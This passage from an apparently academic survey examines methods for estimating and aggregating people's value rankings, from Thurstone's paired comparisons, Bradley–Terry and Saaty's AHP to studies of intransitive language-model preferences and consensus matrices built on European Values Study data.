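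These ratios show that reading the reasons helps, but they don't show that the full method is accurate. The researchers tested only pairs on which their methods disagreed, so the results give little evidence about the rest. The evaluators had also read the reasons, which gave an advantage to any method that relied on them. Counting how often a participant's reasons mentioned each value did almost as well as the full method, so most of the improvement may have come from the reasons rather than the points. Finally, the evaluators were judging other people's priorities, and Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants themselves would be better.

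The two sources of evidence can give opposite results. Leadership had the best average rank when Liscio and colleagues counted mentions in the reasons, and the worst when they used the points alone. They measured the difference between each person's two rankings with a distance that adds two for every pair of values ranked in opposite ways and one for every pair tied in only one of the rankings. For five values, the maximum distance is 20, and the average was 8.

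Liscio and colleagues hoped to use these conflicts to decide whom to consult first. They trained a language model to recognise the five values in participants' reasons, then simulated asking participants whether it had classified their reasons correctly, using the annotators' labels as the answers. In each round, they selected the people whose points and reasons conflicted most, expecting their answers to improve the model fastest.

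This worked no better than choosing people at random. One likely cause is that many of those selected had written very little. If a participant mentions only one value, the other four tie at zero in the ranking based on her reasons, while the ranking based on her points usually has fewer ties. The distance between the two rankings is then large even though she hasn't contradicted herself.

### What the table decides in advance

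With points alone, cost-effectiveness came first or tied for first for every participant. The table links it to all six options, so it always scores 100. Every option linked to self-determination is also linked to nature, so self-determination can never score higher than nature. For the same reason, leadership can never score higher than cooperation. Whatever participants choose, the table limits six of the ten pairs to one direction or a tie.

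Five values can be put in 120 total orders, but participants could produce only five of these, however they divided their points. On average, more than half of all points went to the two most popular options, which the table links to all five values. Points for these options raise every value's score equally, so they don't affect the ranking.

An inferred ranking therefore depends on which options the organisers offered. If the consultation had left out large-scale generation, and the participant in the example had given those 20 points to the market instead, leadership and cooperation would have tied with cost-effectiveness at 100. Nature would have dropped from second place to joint last, with 70, even though she cared about the landscape just as much. The corrections can make a ranking more personal, but only for people who give reasons, and those reasons are still about the options offered.

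Rokeach's survey avoids this problem because it doesn't involve any options. But it asks people how important each value is without saying how much of it is at stake, which is what Keeney objected to. The consultation asks people to divide support among specific policies, which is closer to the comparison he wanted. The table loses most of that advantage because it records only whether a value is relevant to a policy, not how much the policy would promote or harm it. A participant who opposes wind farms because they would spoil the landscape can show this only by giving her points to other policies.

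### Ties, gaps and strength

Siebert and colleagues assume completeness, although they accept that a person may find some values incomparable. They chose complete rankings as a first step because partial orders are hard to combine fairly. Lera-Leri and colleagues, who combine the estimated rankings into a collective one, say researchers typically use rankings because a ranking is the least restrictive structure that still compares every pair.

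The ties in these rankings are therefore ambiguous. Leadership and cooperation both score 80 in the example, so the method records the participant as indifferent between them. She might care about them equally, be unable to compare them, or have a clear preference that she could not express through the six policies. A tie between two values she never mentioned is even weaker evidence of indifference. The evaluators could answer "I do not know" when they lacked information, but the method has no way to record a comparison as unknown.

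A ranking also does not record strength of preference. The scores of 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70 are not a reliable measure of it either, because a value's score depends on how many options the table links to it as well as on how much the participant cares about it. Cost-effectiveness would score 100 even for someone who hardly thought about money. Converting the scores to a ranking at least removes their false precision.

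Some later uses of the data require information that the rankings lack. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates for the 876 participants to group people with similar values. Its model gives each participant a weight for every value, with the weights adding up to 1, and a ranking doesn't determine these weights.

Liscio and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the binary table with a matrix comparing every pair of values. The matrix could represent preferences that aren't transitive, which neither Rokeach's lists nor the estimated rankings can do. If it also allowed empty cells, researchers could leave a pair blank when a participant's points and reasons gave no evidence about it.

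## Pairwise comparisons fitted to a single scale

Researchers have asked people to compare moral matters two at a time since at least the 1920s. The answers can contain cycles and blanks, but researchers have usually converted them into one number for each item, which rules out both.

### Thurstone's scale of offences

For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago every possible pair from a list of 19 offences, which included vagrancy, forgery and homicide. In each of the 171 pairs, students had to underline the more serious offence, guessing if the two seemed equally serious. Offences are kinds of act, not general standards like freedom or fairness, and the students compared them only by seriousness, but the method works the same way for any list, including a list of values.

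Thurstone's main idea was that the share of people who agree on a comparison shows how far apart two items are. If 90 per cent say that A is worse than B, and only 55 per cent say that B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart than B and C. To turn shares into distances, he assumed that an offence doesn't feel equally serious on every occasion. Its felt seriousness varies around an average, following a bell curve. Someone comparing two offences has a momentary impression of each and picks the one that seems worse. If the averages are far apart, the impressions rarely come in the wrong order. In symbols,

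P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / σ)

Here a and b are the average seriousness of the two offences, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If 55 per cent of people judge one offence worse than the other, the two are 0.13σ apart, and if 90 per cent do, they are 1.28σ apart, about ten times as far. Among the students, 75.4 per cent thought forgery worse than bootlegging, so those two offences are 0.69σ apart.

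Thurstone placed each offence on the scale using its distances from all the others, and set vagrancy, the least serious, at zero. Rape came first and homicide second, and all four sex offences ranked above every property offence. But when students compared the top two directly, 56 per cent thought homicide was worse. Rape came first on the scale because students judged it more serious than the other 17 offences by wider margins overall. Thurstone noted that the discrepancy might only reflect unreliable data, and 266 people tossing coins would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The scale cannot show both results, as a table of comparisons can, because it has to put one offence above the other.

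Thurstone tested the scale by using it to predict the share of people who would think one offence worse than another. For example, he predicted that 83 per cent would think seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did. Many predictions were closer than this, but some were off by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9. These predictions used a separate estimate of how much the felt seriousness of each offence varied. When building the scale, Thurstone had assumed that this variation was the same for all offences, which would have given a prediction of 76 per cent for seduction against forgery. The good fit therefore required both a scale position and an estimate of variability for each offence.

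The model describes one person who answers the same question many times, but Thurstone had one answer from each of 266 people. He called this "a weak point in the argument". If a quarter of the students put bootlegging above forgery, everyone may have been wavering, or a quarter may have firmly disagreed with the rest, and the scale would be the same in both cases. The scale also measures agreement rather than strength of feeling, so if every student thought smuggling very slightly worse than vagrancy, the distance between the two offences would be infinite.

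In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone gave a test of whether people's comparisons fit a single scale. The distance between any two items on the scale must match, within measurement error, the distance found by comparing them directly. If A is one unit above B, and B is one unit above C, then a direct comparison must put A about two units above C.

About 70 years later, Mark Stone repeated the study with 260 students and the same pairs. In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Stone (2000) reports a correlation of 0.51 between the old and new scores and calls the similarity remarkable. That seems generous, since at that level the old scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. Homicide had replaced rape as the most serious crime, and bootlegging, which students had taken more seriously during Prohibition, had fallen the most.

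### The Bradley–Terry model

A simpler formula gives each item i a positive score sᵢ:

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

In the Bradley-Terry model, if freedom has a score of 4 and safety a score of 1, a person chooses freedom over safety four times out of five. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Developers now also use it to train language models on people's choices between answers. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the model's results are usually very similar to those of Thurstone's model.

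In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose a person chooses freedom over safety 80 per cent of the time, and safety over fairness 80 per cent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so the model predicts odds of 16 to 1 for freedom over fairness, or 94 per cent. Thurstone's model, with equal variation, predicts 95 per cent. Someone who chose freedom over fairness only 70 per cent of the time would fit neither model, even though her usual choices still rank freedom first, safety second and fairness third.

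A person whose choices fit the model can still give answers that form a cycle. With the odds above, someone who answers each of the three questions once will produce a cycle about 7.5 per cent of the time. The two possible cycles are equally likely, at about 3.8 per cent each, and Hamilton and colleagues show that this equality is equivalent to the rule that odds multiply. Under the model, then, cycles occur only by chance. If a person produces one cycle much more often than its reverse, no set of scores can describe her choices.

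### What the scores conceal

Researchers can fit scores to answers that form a cycle, but the scores alone can't distinguish a firm cycle from indifference or incomparability. For a given set of comparisons, the scores depend only on how many each value wins. Suppose someone always chooses freedom over safety, safety over fairness and fairness over freedom, and answers each question equally often. Each value wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. Someone who cares equally about the three values and tosses a coin each time would get the same scores, as would someone who finds them incomparable and picks at random because the question requires an answer.

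The model also ranks pairs that nobody compared. If people compare freedom with safety and safety with fairness, the scores also rank freedom against fairness. This helps with long lists because nobody has to judge every pair, but it means no pair can be left unranked.

The scores can't represent a value that a person puts first every time, because it never loses a comparison and no finite score is high enough for it. To keep the estimates finite, Hamilton and colleagues assume that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. The model therefore can't represent someone who gives freedom lexical priority over safety, although her preference is easy to write down as an order.

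The model fits the choice between careers from the small-improvement argument less well. Suppose a person chooses the better-paid clarinet career over the original one 99 times out of 100, and is equally likely to choose the original clarinet career or the legal one. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the model implies that she chooses the better-paid clarinet career over the legal one 99 per cent of the time. An extra ten dollars would then decide between the clarinet and the law as reliably as it decides between the two clarinet careers, which is implausible. In the model, a near-certain choice implies a large difference in value, but people can also be certain about a tiny difference between two things that are otherwise alike.

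### Saaty's ratios

In Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, people state directly how much more one item matters than another. A 1 means that the two matter equally, 3 that one matters moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more, with even numbers for judgements in between. *How to make a decision* (Saaty, 1990) arranges the answers in a table and gives each reverse comparison the reciprocal number. For example, if freedom is 3 times as important as safety, safety is a third as important as freedom.

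Suppose someone puts freedom over safety by 3, safety over fairness by 3, and freedom over fairness by 2:

| | Freedom | Safety | Fairness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Safety | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Fairness | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.16 |

If her answers were consistent, every cell would be the ratio of two weights, and freedom over fairness would be 3 × 3 = 9. Because they aren't, Saaty looks for weights that, when multiplied by the table, give the same weights scaled by a single number. Mathematicians call these weights an eigenvector and the number its eigenvalue. For the first row, 1 × 0.54 + 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.16 = 1.76, which is about 3.26 times freedom's weight of 0.54. The other two rows give the same multiple.

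Saaty proves that for n items this multiple equals n if the table is consistent and is larger if it isn't. He therefore measures inconsistency by how far the multiple exceeds n, divided by n − 1, which here is 0.26 / 2 = 0.13. Dividing this by the average result for tables filled in at random, usually taken to be 0.58 for three items, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.22. Saaty accepts the weights if the ratio is about 0.10 or less, and otherwise tries to improve the judgements.

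The weights match none of the person's three answers. They make freedom 1.8 times as important as safety (she said 3), safety 1.8 times as important as fairness (she said 3), and freedom 3.3 times as important as fairness (she said 2). If she changed the 2 to a 4, the consistency ratio would fall to 0.06 and Saaty would accept her weights, even though her other two answers still imply that freedom is 9 times as important as fairness.

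Her answers are inconsistent as ratios, but they contain no cycle, since all three fit the order freedom, safety, fairness. The consistency ratio does not measure whether a person's preferences can be put in order. A second person with the same order might answer "extremely more", a 9, each time. Her 9s for freedom over safety and safety over fairness imply 81 for freedom over fairness, but the scale stops at 9, so her consistency ratio is 0.48. A third person puts freedom over safety, safety over fairness and fairness over freedom, each by 2. His preferences form a cycle, but his consistency ratio is 0.43, lower than hers.

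Saaty could reply that the second person misused the method, which requires items of the same order of magnitude. He says that nobody can usefully compare the size of a football with that of Mount Everest. This requirement is sensible for weights, but it excludes people who think some values matter vastly more than others. Keeney's objection to judging importance without specifying amounts also applies.

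### When a new option reverses the order

Saaty also compares options in pairs, one value at a time. For each value, he converts the comparisons into shares that add up to 1. He then multiplies each share by the value's weight and adds up the results for each option. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear pointed out that adding an option can reverse the order of two others. This is known as rank reversal, and it can happen even if nobody changes their mind about those two.

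In the city example, suppose freedom and safety have equal weight. The scheme for hiring guards is 3 times as good as the curfew for freedom, and the curfew is 4 times as good as the guards for safety. Then someone proposes a second curfew plan that is exactly as good as the first on both values:

| Options available | Option | Share for freedom | Share for safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Guards | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
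| Two | Curfew | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| Three | Guards | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.356 |
| Three | Each curfew plan | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.322 |

The curfew wins at first, but the guards win once a copy of the curfew plan is added. The two curfew plans split the shares between them, which reduces the curfew's lead on safety from 0.60 to 0.33, while the guards' lead on freedom falls only from 0.50 to 0.40.

Saaty replied that some reversals are reasonable because what people want can depend on what else is available. For example, something may be worth less to them once it is no longer rare. That might apply to hats or paintings, but it's hard to see why a second curfew plan on paper should make the first one worse for the city. For cases like this, the method has an "ideal" mode, which gives the best option on each value a score of 1 and scores the others in proportion. The curfew then beats the guards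 by 0.67 to 0.63, and adding a copy doesn't change that result.

The ideal mode doesn't prevent every reversal. Suppose the new option is a total lockdown, which is worse than the guards for freedom but 9 times as good for safety. The lockdown now sets the standard for safety, so the curfew's safety score falls from 1 to 0.44 and the guards' from 0.25 to 0.11. The guards then beat the curfew by 0.56 to 0.39. This happens because the meaning of the weights has changed. "Equally important" now compares the freedom under the best option for freedom with the safety a lockdown provides, rather than the safety a curfew provides. Someone who understood this would give safety more weight after the lockdown was proposed, and decision analysts who ask about swings would ask her for new weights.

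### Do people choose in cycles?

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose in predictable cycles, so a method that removes cycles may discard real preferences. He offered people gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, some participants ignored the small difference in chance and took the larger prize. When choosing between the first and last gambles, they took the better chance, because the difference was too large to ignore. The Christmas ornaments produced a cycle in a similar way, because small differences in one respect were ignored.

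Tversky chose his eight participants from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of such cycles in an earlier session, so the experiment can't show how common cycles are. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a different objection in 2011. A person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if she has a transitive order every time she chooses. Suppose one person's priorities change from day to day, and each of the three orders that formed a cycle by majority vote is equally likely on any day. Over many days, she chooses freedom over safety, safety over fairness, and fairness over freedom, each two-thirds of the time. In their experiment with gambles like Tversky's, Regenwetter and his co-authors found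 that transitive orders that change could account for the choices of almost all participants.

This defends transitivity but doesn't justify using a single scale. A Bradley–Terry model would give this person's three values equal scores and predict an even split for every pair, so it would miss both her ranking on any particular day and the pattern in her choices.

### Several orderings in one language model

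Similar patterns appear when researchers repeatedly ask language models to choose between two items. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted such choices with a version of Thurstone's model, which gives each item a single score and treats inconsistencies as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested that assumption on seven openly available models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).

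Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each of four 50-item lists and had to choose one item every time. Two lists had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). For the other two, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

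The test used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. Choice rates predicted from Bradley–Terry scores always meet this condition. Every model violated it on every list by more than random noise around a single ordering would produce, even when the question's wording and the order of the two items stayed the same. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

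Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the mixture picks an ordering at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to that ordering's scores. Some answers can also be random choices with equal odds. To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, they held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering, and it helped most with the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

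The mixture fitted to human answers to the Moral Machine contains three orderings. One, with 59 per cent of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, ranks doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third, with 15 per cent, resembles neither. An average over all the answers would hide this split. However, the answers came from many people, so the orderings may belong to different people.

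A model can produce several orderings without holding several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, which is actually 19th by population, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Population is a matter of fact, so these differences don't reflect different values. Chawla and colleagues call such cases structured confusion, and they interpret the orderings as coherent value systems only for tasks that involve values. But confusion could affect moral answers too.

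Several orderings can't explain all the violations either. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, yet its answers to them also failed the transitivity test. Preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. The person choosing between clarinet and law would violate it if an extra ten dollars settled the easy choice but left her only slightly in favour of the better-paid clarinet career over law. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully distinguish multiple orderings from this sort of effect, in which the apparent merits of similar items rise and fall together. They also have no independent evidence, such as the models' written reasoning, that the orderings exist.

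Another approach drops the assumption of an underlying order. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, give each pair its own odds. To avoid fitting noise, they require a small number of patterns to account for most of the table of odds. They tested this on professional matches in the video game StarCraft II, where one strategy can beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first. In the version that predicted best, more than 70 per cent of the possible trios of players violated transitivity. The odds no longer define an overall ranking, so anyone who needs one must add a rule, such as ranking players by their average strength against the others.

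### Learning weights from choices between options

Thurstone asked people to compare the items he wanted to score. Researchers can instead ask people to compare options, and infer from their choices how much weight they give to each value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, did this with data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were saving time, saving money and comfort. These are hardly moral values, but the same method could apply to freedom and safety.

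A neural network scores every route on each of three values, and these scores are the same for everyone. A value system is a set of weights that add up to 1, and a route's overall score is the weighted sum of its three scores. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two routes' overall scores into the probability of choosing one of them. To find groups of travellers with similar priorities, the program assigns each person to the value system that best predicts their choices, adjusts each system's weights to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps.

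A single value system for everyone matched 80.7 per cent of the average traveller's choices, and giving each of three groups its own raised this to 84.5 per cent. The first group, of about 262 people, gave 92 per cent of the weight to comfort. The second, of about 88, gave 70 per cent to time, and the third, of about 38, gave 89 per cent to cost. The program had no data on why people were travelling, but the groups somewhat reflected it. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group and 9 per cent of the whole sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group as in the sample.

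The evidence for exactly three groups is weak. A division into two groups scored highest on the researchers' measure of how well groups fit their members and how much they differ from each other. The researchers preferred three because the two-group division matched only 81.5 per cent of choices.

The meaning of "comfort" is also unclear. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where these two measures conflicted, the network could score either route as more comfortable. When the program had to find one value system for everyone, it gave comfort 99 per cent of the weight, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this lack of constraint was the reason. Some of the weight on comfort may therefore reflect other reasons for choosing a route.

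Even with clear definitions, the weights would be hard to interpret as degrees of importance. If the network doubled every route's score for time and halved the weight on time relative to the other weights, the choices would stay the same. A person's choices can show how much extra cost she accepts to save an hour, the kind of trade-off Keeney asked for, but not how important time is in general.

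*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to series of decisions. It tests the method on simulated firefighters, who weigh professional procedure against saving lives at all costs, and on simulated drivers, who weigh reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The learned value systems matched about 97 per cent of the firefighters' preferences and 91 per cent of the drivers'. But the researchers gave each simulated agent a set of weights, so the tests show that the method can recover weights that exist, but not whether people have them.

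Both studies assume that each person's value system is a ranking of the options. The 2025 paper acknowledges that human preferences may be incomplete because some values are incommensurable, but its method records every comparison as a preference for one option or the other, or as indifference. The Swiss travellers had to pick one of the two routes every time.

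## Pairwise comparisons kept as a matrix: the European Values Study

Thurstone's method, Saaty's method and the Bradley–Terry model turn comparisons into one number for each item, which removes cycles and gaps. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed keeping the comparisons in a preference matrix, with one cell for each ordered pair of values, and combining many people's matrices into a shared one. They called this "more general" than the total orders, partial orders and rankings of earlier work, and illustrated it with survey data from 34 European countries.

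### The argument for a matrix

Each cell contains a number from 0 to 1. Cells of 0 and 1 can reproduce an order, and numbers in between also show how strong a preference is. In the paper's example, someone prefers environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. A grade of 0.5 means indifference. Lera-Leri and colleagues add that the matrix may be incomplete, with no entry for some pairs.

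A matrix can hold more than a ranking, but it requires more input from each person. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, also call the matrix more general, and note that for m values it needs m² inputs per person, while a ranking needs only m. For ten values, that is 100 inputs instead of 10, or 45 if one answer per pair also settles the reverse comparison.

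The preferences in a matrix also don't have to form an order. Suppose a person's matrix has 0.9 for freedom over safety, 0.9 for safety over fairness and 0.9 for fairness over freedom. This matrix is valid, but it doesn't show which value matters most to her, so anyone who needs to know must add a rule for deciding.

### Measuring the distance to a consensus

In the 2022 paper, a person's value system consists of a list of value labels, a table of judgements and a preference matrix. The judgements score performing and not performing each action from −1 to 1, a form that Abia and colleagues later used. Each person has their own judgements because people interpret the same value differently. At a funeral, for example, wearing black shows respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures may favour white.

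The method combines the judgements first and the preferences second, using the same formula. For preferences, it looks for the shared matrix P_S that makes this distance as small as possible:

U_p = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ wᵢ · |Pᵢ[j, k] − P_S[j, k]|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here Pᵢ is the matrix of member i, wᵢ is that member's weight, and j and k run over the values. The number p, which is at least 1, controls how heavily large disagreements count. Lera-Leri and colleagues took the formula from Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, who could solve it only for p = 1 and p = ∞. Lera-Leri's group showed how to solve it for any p.

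Suppose three people grade freedom over safety at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. At p = 1 the consensus is the median, 0.3, because raising it would bring it closer to one person and further from two. At p = 2 it is the average, 0.47. At p = ∞ only the largest gap counts, so the consensus is 0.55, halfway between 0.2 and 0.9.

The paper calls p = 1 utilitarian, after Jeremy Bentham, and p = ∞ egalitarian, after Rawls. The second label is generous, because Rawls was concerned with the people who have the least, whereas this formula protects whoever is furthest from the consensus, who may be rich and powerful.

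### Religiosity against permissiveness

The European Values Study is a large survey that asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, family and politics. Lera-Leri and colleagues used its 2017 data and treated each country as one member of a society. As in the three-country example that Serramia and colleagues used for selecting norms, the values are religiosity and permissiveness. A country's degree of preference for religiosity is the share of its respondents who call religion important, and its degree of preference for permissiveness is the remaining share. The figure for religiosity ranges from 0.22 in the Czech Republic to 0.94 in Georgia. The researchers say they wanted to illustrate the method, not to draw conclusions about Europe.

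The consensus for religiosity over permissiveness depends on p and on whether large countries count for more. The figures for p = 2 and p = 3 come from a 2024 extension, in which Lera-Leri and colleagues used the same data:

| p | Equal weights | Weights by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With equal weights, religiosity ranks above permissiveness in every case. With population weights, permissiveness ranks higher at p = 1 and p = 2, because Germany, France and Great Britain are large and all have figures below 0.4, but religiosity ranks higher from p = 3. The weighted figure for p = 2 is the average of the national shares, weighted by population, which gives an estimate that 49.5 per cent of people in the 34 countries call religion important.

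With p = 1 and equal weights, the data don't determine whether the consensus favours religiosity or permissiveness, although the paper reports a slight preference for religiosity. In the paper's table, 17 countries have a figure above 0.5 and 17 have one below, and the two closest to the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Moving the consensus between these two brings it closer to 17 countries and takes it equally far from the other 17, so the total distance stays the same. Any figure from 0.48 to 0.51 is therefore equally good, including some that favour permissiveness and 0.5 itself, which means indifference. The solver happened to return 0.504. Letting p fall towards 1 would break the tie at about 0.51, which favours religiosity, but the paper doesn't adopt this or any other tie-breaking rule.

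At p = ∞, the consensus depends only on the lowest and highest values, those of the Czech Republic and Georgia. It is 0.58, halfway between them, and the other 32 countries could have any values in between without changing it. Without Georgia, the highest value would have been Montenegro's 0.87 and the consensus would have been 0.545.

Population has no effect at p = ∞ because the weights drop out of this formula as p grows. Egalitarianism as such does not require this. Salas-Molina and colleagues also raise the weights to the power p, so population still affects the result. With 2021 populations, their version would give about 0.50, turning the comparison that religiosity wins most clearly into a near tie, because Germany and Poland would have the largest weighted gaps.

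The judgements show a further problem with p = ∞. For how favourably divorce is judged under permissiveness, the 2022 paper gives a consensus of 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159, from the same data. Both are valid because only the largest gap in the whole table counts, and it concerns a different question, whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. On that question, the figures for permissiveness run from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. Any consensus figure for divorce from about 0 to 0.3 keeps the divorce gaps smaller than the largest gap, so the formula does not determine which figure to use.

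### What a single comparison can test

Two values give only one comparison, which can't form a cycle, and every country has data for it. A matrix with 0.36 in one cell and 0.64 in the other holds the same information as weights of 0.36 and 0.64, so this example illustrates graded preferences but none of the other advantages of a matrix.

The degrees don't come from comparisons either. The survey asked how important religion is, and the researchers counted everyone who called it unimportant as preferring permissiveness, although someone can care about both or neither. In Azerbaijan, the people counted as permissive were slightly less favourable to homosexual parents (−0.85) than those counted as religious (−0.83).

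Because each degree is a share of people, the result also depends on whether the members are countries or individuals. If they were individuals, each would have a 1 or a 0 for religiosity. If 49.5 per cent had a 1, the consensus at p = 1 would be 0, a complete preference for permissiveness, instead of the 0.444 that the countries produce. At p = ∞ it would be 0.5, even if all but one person agreed.

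### What an empty cell means

A blank cell, like a gap in a partial order, may mean that the person can't compare the two values or that her preference between them isn't known yet. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) draws this distinction, as does *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023), which adds that a committee's preferences may have gaps because its members disagree.

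If a blank means "not asked", it can be reasonable to fill it in. *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* gives an example with nine judges and four alternatives. Three judges consider the first better than the second, three consider the first and third equal, and three consider the second and fourth equal. Nobody has compared the third with the fourth, but it is plausible that the third is better, since the third matches the first and the fourth matches the second. If the judges had compared the third and fourth and found them incomparable, filling in the blank this way would override their answer.

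The distance formula adds up differences between numbers, so it doesn't specify how to treat a blank cell. One option is to skip blanks, but then if 97 people can't compare freedom with safety and three put freedom first, the consensus is a full preference for freedom.

Another option is to enter 0 in both cells for the pair, which is compatible with how Salas-Molina and colleagues describe partial orders. The formula then counts "I can't compare them" partly as opposition. Suppose one person prefers freedom, one prefers safety, and two find them incomparable. At p = 2 the consensus is 0.25 in both cells, and it isn't clear what that means on a scale where 0.5 is indifference.

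*Preference fusion and Condorcet's Paradox under uncertainty* (2017) treats incomparability as a separate relation, alongside indifference and strict preference in either direction. A matrix could also have a separate mark for incomparability, but someone would then have to decide how far that mark is from a numerical entry such as 0.7.

Existing versions of the method only partly handle missing comparisons. The 2024 extension lists complete rankings, partial rankings and complete graded comparisons as data the formula can handle, but not graded comparisons with gaps, the most general kind of matrix. For partial rankings, Salas-Molina and colleagues describe giving each value a range of possible positions. The consensus still assigns every value a position, so it would not preserve a gap that everyone shares.

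### When the shared matrix contains a cycle

Three values are enough to show what the European case could not. Take the three people whose majority preferences formed a cycle. The first ranks freedom, safety, fairness; the second safety, fairness, freedom; and the third fairness, freedom, safety. Their matrices and the resulting consensus are as follows, with the reverse cells left out:

| Comparison | First | Second | Third | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
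|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom over safety | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Safety over fairness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Fairness over freedom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

At p = 1 the method follows the majority on each pair and returns a cycle, although each person's order is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox. A larger p weakens the cycle but doesn't remove it; at p = 10 each cell is still 0.52. The cycle disappears only at p = ∞, where every pair ties and the consensus reflects none of the three people's preferences.

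Even that result depends on how disagreement is measured. Lera-Leri and colleagues consider the largest gap in any single cell, whereas Abia and colleagues minimise the largest distance between the consensus and anyone's whole value system. Suppose this distance is the sum of a person's gaps over the three comparisons. Each person disagrees with the cycle about one pair, a distance of 1, and differs from complete indifference by 0.5 on each of the three pairs, a distance of 1.5. Under this version, p = ∞ therefore gives the cycle too.

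Changing p can't guarantee that the matrix method returns an order. The method respects unanimous preferences and decides each pair separately, since it calculates each cell from the same cell in everyone's matrix. With equal weights, it also doesn't just copy one person's preferences, so by Arrow's theorem it must sometimes fail to return an order.

This can also happen at p = ∞. The first and third people both put freedom over safety but disagree about where fairness belongs. If only they take part, the consensus puts freedom over safety and ties fairness with both values, which is impossible in a ranking.

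One solution is to read these ties as unranked pairs, which gives a partial order where freedom ranks above safety and fairness is unranked against both. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) notes that Arrow's theorem does not apply to incomplete preferences. For example, a rule that ranks a pair only when everyone agrees always returns a consistent partial order. But the paper also proves that if preferences must have a top value (one at least as important as every other) or a bottom value, a rule meeting Arrow's conditions must again copy one person. In the two-person example, neither freedom nor fairness is at least as important as both of the others, so the partial order does not show which value matters most.

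Kemeny's rule chooses the order that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's own orders, instead of deciding each pair separately. For matrices of 0s and 1s, this is the same as using the distance for p = 1 but accepting only orders as answers. The cycle in the example has three disagreements, one with each person. The best orders have four each, and they are the three people's own orders. Kemeny's rule therefore excludes the other three possible orders but leaves these three tied.

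If a rule doesn't decide each pair of values separately, the order it gives two values can depend on where people rank a third. Suppose two people rank freedom, safety, fairness; two rank fairness, freedom, safety; and three rank safety, fairness, freedom. Kemeny's rule chooses safety, fairness, freedom, even though four of the seven put freedom above safety. If the last three people then move fairness to the bottom of their lists, the rule chooses freedom, safety, fairness, which puts freedom above safety although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

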